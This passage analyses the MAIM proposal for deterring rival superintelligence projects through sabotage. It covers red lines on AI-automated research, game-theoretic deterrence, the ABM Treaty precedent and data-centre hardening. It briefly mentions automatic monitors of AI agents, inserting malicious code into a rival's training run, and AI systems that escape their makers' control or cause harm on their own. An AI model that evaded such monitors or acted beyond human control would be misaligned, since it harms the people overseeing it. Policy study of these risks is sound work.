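Their more original argument is that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has said exactly how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. Laws that require people to behave "reasonably" work in a similar way. Delaney adds the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get a jet shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot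 one down.

These examples illustrate uncertainty about the response, but with a recursion the threatening state may also be unsure whether its rival has acted at all. A government knows when its power grid has failed, and radar shows a jet crossing a border, but AI research is harder to observe. Vagueness therefore eases the problem of communicating a line, Abecassis's third condition, but does little to help with monitoring. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold such as "artificial general intelligence" would be too vague to shape anyone's behaviour, and they want governments to keep talking so that they can sharpen whatever line they start with.

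If talks fail, Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the escalation ladder, whose early attacks are meant to signal to the rival that it has crossed a line. But even a victim that knows who attacked it may not know why. Suppose a rival wrecks the cooling system of a company that is training a larger model, has just automated most of its testing and is selling services to the armed forces. The company's government would need a message along with the attack to know which of these activities to stop. The attacker must also detect something before it can send this kind of signal, so an attack cannot make up for poor intelligence.

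### What a rival could conclude in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures that bear directly on this red line. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, reports how much of the company's AI research its Claude models now do. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

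By that measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic found no area that had reached AL5.

By Hendrycks's definition, then, Anthropic has not started a recursion. But in August it had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, three times the 10,000 copies in the illustration. They are not the world-class researchers of that example, but a rival can no longer treat a very large fleet as a warning sign and would have to judge how independently the agents work. Automatic monitors check all their actions, more than a billion decisions in August, and refer about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. The staff who assign the tasks also supervise the agents,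 but an outsider could reasonably wonder how closely.

Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages. A foreign service that had broken into the company's Slack could therefore read much of the same evidence, which supports Hendrycks's view that spies could follow the process. They would still have to judge from the messages how autonomous the research was. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic itself acknowledges it had no standard method to follow and relied on AI to assess work that AI had done.

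OpenAI chose a different measure. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, explains that outsiders depend on such reports because public benchmarks show what a model can do but not how much it speeds up the development of the next one.

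OpenAI's researchers now log 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, the agents' total effort was still less than the humans'. Agents rarely did the high-level planning. OpenAI also aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but it describes this too as working under human supervision. OpenAI could reach its target, and perhaps pass it, without meeting the definition of a recursion.

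Chinese researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other institutions described another scale in September, with five stages of self-improvement, CNA reports. At the first stage, an AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. At the last, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. Epoch's scale measures how much of the work people still do, while the Chinese one measures what the system may change in itself. An AI could therefore do nearly all of a company's routine research and still be at the first Chinese stage, because people had written the procedures. If Washington and Beijing tried to agree on a line, they would have to decide which scale to use.

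Analysts in a rival government could accept every published number and still disagree about whether to act. One might note that Anthropic's figure rose from under 1% to 26% in six months and expect it to approach 100% within another year or two. Another might reply that companies were grading themselves, perhaps to impress investors or, in Anthropic's case, to support its chief executive's call to slow the pace of AI development. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October 2026 RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, states that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. It adds that no AI laboratory systematically reports how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas that AI produced, which is close to what a rival would most want to know.

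Better access may not settle it either. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, had much more access than any spy could count on when it examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both METR's staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers catch up. This is Arnold's problem again, because the details that would best show a rival how dangerous a project is would also help the rival build its own.

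Publication is also voluntary. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders could use public sources to begin estimating how many researchers a company employs and how it divides its computing power. Other measures, such as how researchers spend their time and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, require the company's help. If governments made a certain score the trigger for sabotage, companies near it would have a strong reason to stop reporting or to define their terms in their own favor.

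No government appears to have publicly declared a recursion, or any other degree of automation in AI research, a red line. The closest Chinese statement so far is a November 2026 warning in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that some readers take this to be only the journal's own view, and that it doesn't call for a slowdown. A few days later, President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave few details.

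American analysts are still asking for a definition of dangerous automated AI research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that if AI development ever has to slow down, the government must first specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. They have rules for American companies in mind. A badly chosen threshold for such rules could waste money and time, but one that triggers sabotage could start a war.

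### Drawing the line at chips or computing power

Abecassis's answer is to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in the large data centres that frontier AI requires. The threat would then serve to keep states from developing advanced AI at all, rather than to stop them just before the last stage. The idea is older than MAIM. In a 2023 article in *TIME*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

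A red line based on computing power is much easier to monitor, since large data centres are visible and few companies make the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues supply some of the best evidence for using one. They cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing power behind a model and its results on standard tests, and they call computing power the most robust tracker of AI capabilities. They use this to argue for keeping chips from terrorists and rogue states, but the relationship holds for great powers too. A state could also begin to monitor computing power without inspectors, which partly addresses the circularity that troubles Abecassis.

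Abecassis concedes that an earlier red line would delay some of AI's benefits. This may be an understatement, because a data centre that could support dangerous research could also run medical software or a search engine. Outsiders can count computing power, but a limit on it would not distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary services. The United States and China already have large data centres, so the limit would have to exceed what they have or require them to shut some down.

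A cap on computing power does not end salami slicing either. Delaney suggests that the United States could raise its installed computing power and the size of its training runs so gradually that China never saw a clear moment to intervene. Still, two governments can agree on a number of chips and argue about whether someone has exceeded it, which is harder with a phrase like "fully autonomous". The cap would need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same hardware. DeepSeek's R1 shows the limits of watching data centres, and it also suggests that a cap set in one year could be too generous a few years later.

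If the red line were at chip production, neither government could easily keep a dispute about AI separate from the one about Taiwan. The United States already slows Chinese AI without force by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. China has no equivalent hold over American companies, whose most advanced chips come mostly from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. If Beijing threatened those factories, it would be threatening an island that Washington already tries to deter it from attacking.

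## Whether a threat of sabotage would restrain a determined state

Even if two governments agreed exactly where the red line was, one might want superintelligence badly enough to cross it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise this problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published in the same month as the MAIM proposal. They argue that a state that halts its AI development bears "essentially the same costs" as one that is attacked, because both lose the programme. A government facing that choice might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

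Nuclear deterrence avoids this problem because a state that launches its missiles can expect to lose cities it would have kept through restraint. Under MAIM, a state that proceeds with its project risks mainly the project itself, unless the threatening state escalates as far as attacking other assets.

David Abecassis of MIRI also argued, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, that an attack would not hurt a dedicated rival enough to make it give up. Developers can resume training from a saved copy, so an attack may only delay them, much as the Stuxnet worm delayed Iran's uranium enrichment without ending it.

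Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected its rivals to respond strongly. They add that the threat would be useful even against such a state, because it would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, which would slow its research. It would also have a reason to choose safer methods, because rivals would direct their worst threats at an intelligence recursion.

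The point about protection is weak, since whatever a state spends on defending its project also makes the next attack less likely to work. The point about safer methods is better because it exposes an assumption in the RAND argument. Halting is as bad for a state as being attacked only if the state has to give up its whole AI programme. MAIM asks it to give up only the recursion, so it could go on training ordinary models and selling AI services. An attack on its data centres could end that business too, which gives it a reason not to cross the line. But that reason holds only if the state believes rivals can tell its ordinary work from a recursion, which is hard to do from outside.

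### The choice in numbers

A small invented example shows how much the threat would have to achieve. No writer in the debate has proposed these numbers.

Let *s* be the chance that sabotage works and *G* the value of the prize if it doesn't. Let *C* be the value of the programme that the state would lose to sabotage, and *P* any extra punishment that comes with successful sabotage, such as economic sanctions. Let *R* be the extra value of restraint, for example because the rival also holds back.

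A state that races has a chance of 1 − *s* of winning *G*, and a chance of *s* of losing *C* and suffering *P*. On average it can expect (1 − *s*)*G* − *s*(*C* + *P*). A state that stops loses the programme but gains the benefits of restraint, which leaves it with *R* − *C*. Stopping is the better choice when

*R* + *sP* > (1 − *s*)(*G* + *C*).

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the programme 10. With no punishment and no reward for restraint, the state does better by racing unless sabotage is certain to work. Even if sabotage works nine times in ten, the state expects to gain 1 by racing and to lose 10 by stopping. Denial alone therefore fails here even when sabotage is very reliable, which is the RAND objection in its simplest form.

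The table gives the amounts that *R* or *P* would have to exceed. The last column sets *R* at 10 because it assumes that a state that stops at the red line keeps its ordinary programme.

| Chance that sabotage works | Reward for restraint needed, with no punishment | Punishment needed, with no reward | Punishment needed if the state keeps its programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 1.1 | none |
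| 0.9 | 11 | 12.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 110 | 90 |

If sabotage has a 0.9 chance of succeeding, a punishment slightly worse than losing the programme would be enough to deter the state, and almost any punishment would do if the state could keep its ordinary AI business. If the chance is 0.5, the punishment alone would have to outweigh the prize. Sanctions would hardly be enough against a government that expects to dominate the world, so the threat would probably have to be war.

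The prize also looks larger to a state that fears losing. If its leaders are sure that the rival will otherwise get superintelligence, and think this would be as bad as winning would be good, then winning is worth 200 to them instead of 100. At 0.9, the reward for restraint would have to rise from 11 to 21. A believable promise that the rival will stop too would remove this fear, so it is one of the easiest ways to strengthen the threat.

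Such promises are hard to obtain. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. Both economies would grow most if they cooperated, but in this game each country sabotages the other. That is worse than the outcome Hendrycks and colleagues hope for, in which fear of sabotage keeps states from starting dangerous projects.

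Root then adds AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. This is a little surprising for repeated play, which usually encourages cooperation because each player can punish cheating later. It may not help if the winner of one round could prevent further rounds. Root finds that cooperation becomes possible when he includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse of AI or systems that don't do what their makers intended. In the example above, those dangers would make the prize smaller and restraint more valuable.

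The example is simplified. Leaders may not weigh gains and losses by their averages, and nobody would know the true value of *s*. A government that trusts its own engineers would probably estimate *s* to be lower than its rival does, so both sides could reason carefully and still end up in a confrontation.

### How reliable sabotage would be

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear retaliation a dependable threat. For example, the victim can see the missiles coming and knows who sent them, and its own weapons survive the attack and almost certainly reach their targets. They find all seven features missing or doubtful in MAIM. A cyberattack might not completely stop an AI project, and the project's owner could rebuild a wrecked data centre or move the training elsewhere.

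Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates the RAND commentary he co-wrote and is even more doubtful. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But an attacker trying to interrupt one very large training run might need to hit only a few sites or their power supplies.

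Oscar Delaney's review for IAPS describes a cheaper form of sabotage, in which China could insert malicious code into an American training run or claim to have done so. American commanders might then be afraid to use the finished model for military planning, and the project would lose much of its strategic value without damage to the hardware.

Repeated attempts are a bigger problem for the threat. If sabotage stops nine attempts in ten, and the state rebuilds and tries again each time, the chance that sabotage has stopped every attempt is 81% after two and about 48% after seven. But if each attack delayed the project by six months, seven would delay it by three and a half years. Hendrycks and Khoja only claim that MAIM could delay destabilizing projects "for some years", so by their standard this would count as a success.

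A shorter delay could also be enough to restrain a state that is seeking dominance. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States when they wrote, so a setback of that length would have erased the American lead even if the Americans could rebuild everything. A reader commenting under their article adds that stealing a model is arguably sabotage too, since it narrows the gap. Either method would work only if the attacker kept its own project moving, and Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself.

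Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a saboteur can deter while staying hidden, but in the example it does so through *s*, the chance that the project fails. It can do much less with *P* and *R*, because a state can't threaten sanctions or offer matching restraint while denying any role in the attack. So the less reliable sabotage is, the more openly the threatening state has to act.

### Whether the attacker would go through with it

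The state making the threat also has to worry about how its rival would retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem with MAIM's credibility. They point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China disabled an American project by hacking, it would run some risk of nuclear war, and the risk would be greater if it used a missile. Its leaders might prefer to accept the risks of American superintelligence.

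They also say that if Washington refused to accept MAIM, it could commit in advance to massive retaliation, protect its AI projects against attack and make them hard for outsiders to assess. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than a standoff without agreed red lines. If both sides adopted this strategy, each would be threatening to attack the other's projects and to retaliate massively for attacks on its own.

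Hendrycks and Khoja think attitudes will change, making it easier for a state to justify disrupting a bid for dominance, both at home and abroad. They note that most people in 1930 would have found mutual assured destruction absurd. The example does show how quickly strategic ideas can change, but that idea took hold after two atomic bombs had destroyed cities and several countries had built arsenals. Training a large AI model is still ordinary business. Governments might change their minds only after an AI disaster or an obvious breakthrough, when there might be little time left for sabotage.

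Cyberattacks would need a smaller change of attitude, since states already carry them out routinely. Delaney orders the options by severity: cyberattacks, hiring criminals to cut cables or damage grid connections, assassinating researchers, missile strikes and nuclear detonations. He expects each step to be much less likely than the one before. This is a problem for MAIM, because the quiet methods that a government would use most readily cause the damage that a determined rival could most easily repair. The least believable threats are those that could disable a whole AI industry for years, such as a nuclear burst high in the atmosphere that ruined electronics across a continent.

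Mazarr argues that if superintelligence would let its owner block an attack, a state that thinks it is close to building one has a strong reason to hurry, because the threat against it will soon stop working. Its rival, knowing this, has a reason to attack early, even on poor evidence. He and his colleagues warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja expect warnings and gradual escalation to reduce this danger.

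Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would give one country a decisive lead. They suggest that AI may keep improving gradually, that China could steal the leading models, and that nuclear powers could protect their missile systems from AI-enabled attacks. If they are right, American superintelligence would threaten China less, and China would have less reason to risk a war to stop it. The United States would also gain less by racing. MAIM would then be weak but also less necessary.

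### Delaney's estimate

Delaney divides MAIM's forecast into three steps. In December 2025 he estimated a probability of about 70% that China will expect to lose its power, about 60% that it will then attack, and about 60% that the United States will then back down. He counts the second step as happening only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months. Multiplying the three gives about 25% for the whole forecast.

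Delaney describes the steps as "largely independent". Multiplying his figures doesn't require independence if each one already takes the earlier steps as given, which is how he words them. But it is unclear whether the final figure, 60%, is an estimate for the situations in which China has attacked. Delaney himself says China is less likely to attack if it expects strong American escalation. If Chinese leaders judge Washington at all well, they will attack mostly when the Americans are inclined to back down, so the Americans would be more likely to back down after an attack than in general.

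But if everyone became convinced that superintelligence meant world dominance, China would have more reason to attack and the United States more reason to refuse to stop. If the last 60%, the chance that the United States would give in, is a general estimate of American caution made without assuming an attack, the combined figure could be anywhere from 14% to 42%. It would be 14% if China tended to attack mainly when the Americans were determined to continue, and 42% if it attacked only when they would give in.

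The definition of the second step causes another problem. If Chinese attacks delayed American AI by six months, the delay would have happened whether or not Washington then backed down. By Delaney's own figures, the chance of such a delay is 42%, so the 25% is better read as the chance of a delay followed by an American concession. The 25% also doesn't clearly cover the case in which the threat works best, where Washington expects an attack and never starts to race. Delaney recognises this possibility, and adds that Washington might still race in secret.

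His figure still helps show where people disagree. Someone who is certain that China will feel threatened, but thinks the governments have a 50% chance of taking each of the second and third steps, would also arrive at 25%.

### How people decide in exercises

No government has had to decide whether to stop a rival's superintelligence, but researchers have asked people to act out similar decisions. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, participants played the president's senior security advisers in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser. The scenario began with a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to trace, and participants had to recommend a response. RAND ran the scenario four times with different participants.

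The scenario reproduces the position of a government that has to decide how to respond to covert sabotage of its AI projects before it knows whom to blame. The designers wrote in the uncertainty about the attacker, so it isn't evidence that real attacks will be hard to trace.

Another exercise bears more directly on a state's determination. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on Two Moonshots, a scenario in a RAND series about the days after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Participants disagreed about how much time the government had, largely because they meant different things by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive American response.

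This supports one of MAIM's assumptions, that governments will act more boldly once they believe a rival is about to pull ahead. The same participants' plans would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Officials normally use those procedures to challenge weak intelligence, so the people most willing to act might be the most likely to act by mistake. The players faced no real consequences for being wrong, and the exercise was about American policy, so it offers little evidence of how leaders in Beijing would behave.

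### Views from Washington, Beijing and Moscow

Jacob Stokes, whose list of options included bombing, recommends another exercise in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He urges policymakers to rehearse an American intervention against a Chinese AGI project, including its timing and methods. He also advises them to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, which could restore the balance without stopping any AGI project.

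The paper is more cautious than the headlines about bombing suggest. Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is close or already exists, and asks how it would affect the two countries' power. He concludes that it would not automatically bring dominance, because its owner would have to use it for valuable tasks at a reasonable cost. He also warns that AGI's arrival may be neither sudden nor observable. Both points weaken the case for a strike, but he still includes strikes among the options. By TechRadar's account, he thinks cyberattacks on an AGI system might not provoke large-scale retaliation, which is a more optimistic view than Wildeford and Delaney's.

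Stokes describes China's intentions as a "messy and still-developing mix". AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the guiding goal for Chinese AI developers that it is for Silicon Valley, and it may never be. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports on official thinking, Chinese experts do not currently see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They tend to see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

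If that is right, Delaney's 70% describes what Chinese leaders may come to believe, and he expects their awareness to grow. There is little sign yet that Beijing thinks the stakes justify a war. The *Qiushi* warning about an intelligence explosion suggests some concern in party circles, but about human survival rather than American power.

The Chinese press reacted angrily to Stokes's paper. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Communist Party-owned newspaper Global Times, compared attacks on civilian infrastructure to terrorism and declared that "China will not let this fantasy succeed". It warned that the global digital order would collapse once any country's supercomputers or power grids could count as a strategic threat, and called for international cooperation on AI. "Utterly reckless" (2026), an article on the news site Guancha (观察者网), objected that the proposal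 used a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking China's civilian infrastructure.

These articles are not government statements, and state media would probably condemn any proposal to bomb China. But they reject the idea that a data centre can be a legitimate target, which MAIM requires both governments to accept. They also do not suggest that China might attack American projects. A Chinese government that wanted to practise MAIM would have to either drop this argument or rely on covert attacks it could deny.

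*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the American think tank CSIS, predicts that Beijing will conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses in AI to avoid a premature clash with the United States. It also expects China to gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more, so that at least one laboratory can nearly match the Americans. Concentrating the chips would make Chinese AI easier to sabotage, but secrecy would make it harder for Washington to know when to try. The worked example considers only stopping and racing openly, but a state could also race in secret.

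Russia may have a stronger motive for sabotage than China. Delaney points out that it cannot otherwise compete in AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a state in its position might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece promoting MAIM, also predicts that America's rivals would not "stand idly by" while it gained a monopoly on power. These are all Western predictions. Neither the Russian nor the Chinese government appears to have said publicly that it would sabotage an American AI project, so an American president would have to guess from their interests whether they would do it.

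## Whether data centres should be kept vulnerable

Governments and companies can make sabotage more or less likely to work by how they build and guard their data centres. The less likely it is to work, the heavier the punishment a rival needs to back it up, so protecting data centres can greatly weaken the rival's threat.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states should leave their AI projects open to attack, citing the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a model. Several RAND researchers instead want the United States to make its data centres harder to cripple, so that a frightened rival has less reason to attack them.

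### What the ABM Treaty limited

An anti-ballistic missile is an interceptor that destroys an incoming nuclear warhead. The United States and the Soviet Union were both building such defences by the late 1960s, and in May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting them. Each country could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States defended a missile field in North Dakota, then closed the system in 1976, a few months after it became fully operational.

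A nationwide missile defence can make a surprise attack more attractive. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one side destroys 900 of the other's on the ground. A defence that can stop 100 missiles would be little use against the full force, but it might stop the remaining 100. A government with such a defence could be tempted to strike first, and its rival, knowing this, might attack before it could. The rival would also build more missiles to overwhelm the defence. Without nationwide defences, neither side had these reasons to attack or to build more missiles.

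The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty left American and Soviet cities exposed, but both countries could still protect their weapons. They kept missiles in concrete silos and hid others in submarines, and the treaty let each country defend a missile field. Nuclear deterrence depended on this combination, because weapons that survived a first strike could be used against the attacker's cities.

### Checking compliance without inspectors

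Each government checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and other sensors, known as national technical means, and no agency inspected either country's defences. Both promised not to interfere with these sensors or use deliberate concealment to evade them.

The United States and the Soviet Union took their doubts to a Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private in Geneva at least twice a year. Each side sent a commissioner and a delegation. The commission had no neutral chairman and took no votes, so it could settle a question only if both governments agreed. It still proved useful. In the 1970s the Americans suspected that the Soviets were testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited. They raised the matter in the commission, and the activity stopped soon afterwards.

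The commission did less well with the radar near Krasnoyarsk. Because a large radar deep inside a country could guide interceptors, the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from any border and pointing across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, and complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain.

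The dispute lasted six years. The Soviets let three members of the US Congress visit the unfinished site in 1987, but this did not end it. In 1988 the Reagan administration said it could not conclude a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons while the radar stood. Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted that treaty, and in 1989 it agreed to dismantle the radar and admitted that building it had been a violation.

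The treaty ended because the United States no longer wanted it. Either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying that the United States needed defences against missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. In 2018 he presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past American defences and said that they were a response to the withdrawal.

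### What carries over to AI

The ABM Treaty is a useful precedent because it worked for three decades between two permanent members of the Security Council. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites, which the other could not veto, so neither had to accept foreign inspectors. Washington and Beijing could set up a commission for AI like the treaty's and use it to discuss a suspicious construction site before either acted. The Krasnoyarsk radar dispute also suggests that a government can sometimes end a violation without an attack, by withholding something the violator wants.

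But satellites cannot check nearly as much in AI. They might spot a huge data centre going underground, because excavation and power lines are hard to hide, but they cannot see whether the AI inside is doing research. MAIM relies on spies and hackers for that, whereas the ABM Treaty never required either side to tolerate spies in its ministries. Inspectors could replace the spies and hackers, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, that civilian and military AI are so alike, and so widely used, that inspectors who could tell them apart would also learn economic and military secrets. Interceptors were much easier to limit because they have no civilian use.

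The two governments also controlled their own missile defences, whereas private companies do most advanced AI work. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two rival states that first choose how closely to oversee their own AI industries. Until AGI arrives, they then repeatedly choose whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that cannot see into its own industry cannot prove to a rival that it is complying. The paper also finds that verification becomes less effective as AGI seems to get closer, because less time remains to punish cheating. The superpowers had time to argue for six years about an unfinished radar, but a rival that suspected an intelligence recursion might have only months.

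Another difference is that missile defence was extremely difficult, whereas companies can make data centres less vulnerable by ordinary engineering. In his chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller attributes mutual nuclear vulnerability far more to physics than to any American desire to remain vulnerable. The treaty mostly formalised a weakness that neither side knew how to escape. Mueller notes that keeping the American AI industry vulnerable on purpose would be hard, because it is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs to private firms. A government would have to stop those firms from taking precautions that make business sense. Since the attacks on data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, it would also have to explain why they should not defend themselves against smaller powers. Roughly the same concern about smaller powers led Bush to leave the ABM Treaty.

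The analogy is weakest on what states should leave exposed. Under the treaty, each side could threaten what the other valued while its own means of retaliation stayed safe. Under MAIM, states would expose the projects that might produce decisive new weapons, so that rivals could destroy them before the weapons exist. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that this exposure is needed because a superintelligence could remove a rival's ability to retaliate.

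James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, doubts that it could. He argues that nobody could test a perfect missile defence or a disarming first strike under real conditions, and that the other side has many ways to defeat them, such as decoys, unpredictable flight paths and bombs smuggled into harbours. If he is right, a nuclear power could still retaliate against a rival with superintelligence and would have much less need to keep that rival's data centres vulnerable.

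### The case for protecting the data centres

Mueller, who also co-wrote the RAND commentary on MAIM, writes that a state can discourage an attack on an AI project by protecting it, threatening to retaliate, or making peace more attractive to the rival. He lists deliberate vulnerability as a way to reassure a rival but points out that a state "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure".

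Protection includes intercepting attacks, hiding or hardening targets and keeping spare capacity. Most of these measures are in place before the rival decides whether to attack, so they work even if the rival doubts every promise and threat. They also do little to help a state attack anyone. Retaliation is cheaper for a country that already has powerful armed forces, but the prospect of it may not deter a saboteur who expects to stay hidden.

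The two approaches suggest different places to build. Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centres far from cities, whereas Mueller mentions that a state could make its threats more believable by putting possible targets near civilians, since an attack would then be more likely to escalate. He does not recommend this, and he is right not to, because the people living nearby would bear the risk.

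Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the case for protection into a strategy for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The name echoes the Cold War idea of nuclear forces that could "ride out" an attack and still respond. Their premise is that governments' expectations may be the most dangerous part of the AI race. If leaders think the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, they may take risks they would otherwise avoid, whether or not the advantage is real.

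In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller says that treating the competition as a winner-takes-all race draws attention away from how to keep the competition stable. David Frelinger adds that countries behave unpredictably when everything depends on expectations about the future, and that some of their fears are "self-induced". A threat of preventive sabotage is risky for the same reason, because a government that carried it out would be attacking on the basis of a forecast.

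Frelinger and Mueller's strategy has two main parts. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack would not stop its progress, and it would develop ways to counter new military uses of AI as rivals produced them. They want to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes and to leave future leaders as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

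*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review, points out that if AI began to improve itself rapidly, a country might survive every attack and still fall too far behind for its resilience to matter. This is probably the weakest part of the strategy. The reviewer also finds it contradictory to doubt that spies could detect AGI while relying on a new intelligence centre to spot dangerous applications. This objection is weaker, because an agency that misread a Chinese project might buy an unnecessary defence under Rideout but might start a war under MAIM.

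Mazarr calls his alternative "Resilient Equilibrium". He thinks that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, with gains in some fields long before others. Scientific discoveries still have to be tested and products manufactured, so even a large lead would take years to turn into power. There would then be no single moment when one state could dominate the rest, or when its rivals would have a clear reason to strike. He expects a series of separate dangers, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen or a system causing harm on its own, and destroying another country's data centres would not remedy most of them.

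He therefore proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. He also wants Washington to learn as much as it can about Chinese AI, keep investing so that it does not fall far behind, and prepare society for attacks and accidents. This preparation would extend well beyond data centres to infrastructure, cybersecurity and disaster recovery.

Mazarr's main historical argument is that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which made a first strike pointless. Under MAIM, a first strike is the normal way to enforce the rules. He wants the United States to be able to absorb an attack and retaliate in many ways.

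He concedes that beliefs may matter as much as facts, and that a government expecting a sudden, decisive advantage might attack anyway. His promise of restraint would be weakest in that case. Neither RAND strategy gives outsiders a way to stop a project that is about to lose control of its AI. MAIM offers a crude one, which would be harder to use against a well-protected site.

### Burying, dispersing and securing

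Putting a data centre underground protects it from most bombs and missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues cite no source for their estimates of the cost and delay, but if the estimates are right, the delay may matter more than the money. A company with a six-month lead would lose it by stopping work for two years to build underground, although it could keep working on the surface during construction. An underground data centre would still have power lines and some cooling equipment exposed above ground.

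Hardening is also less useful when an attacker would lose almost nothing by trying, because, as Mueller notes, a lower chance of success then deters little. Suppose that stopping a project is worth 100 to a rival and protection has cut its chance of success to one in twenty. An attempt is then worth 5 on average. The rival would expect to lose far more than that from a missile strike that might start a war, but it might lose less from a deniable cyberattack, which would then still be worth trying.

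Spreading a training run across several sites can make it more or less vulnerable to sabotage, depending on how developers organise the training. Suppose a run uses ten sites and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of disabling each one. If the run can continue with eight sites, it has about a 93% chance of surviving. If it needs all ten, the chance is only 35%, compared with 90% for a run at a single site facing the same odds. Developers can make a run less fragile by letting each site train its own copy of the model and combining the results only occasionally. This also reduces the traffic between sites, but usually makes training less efficient. Several medium-sized data centres are also harder for a foreign government to recognise as one project.

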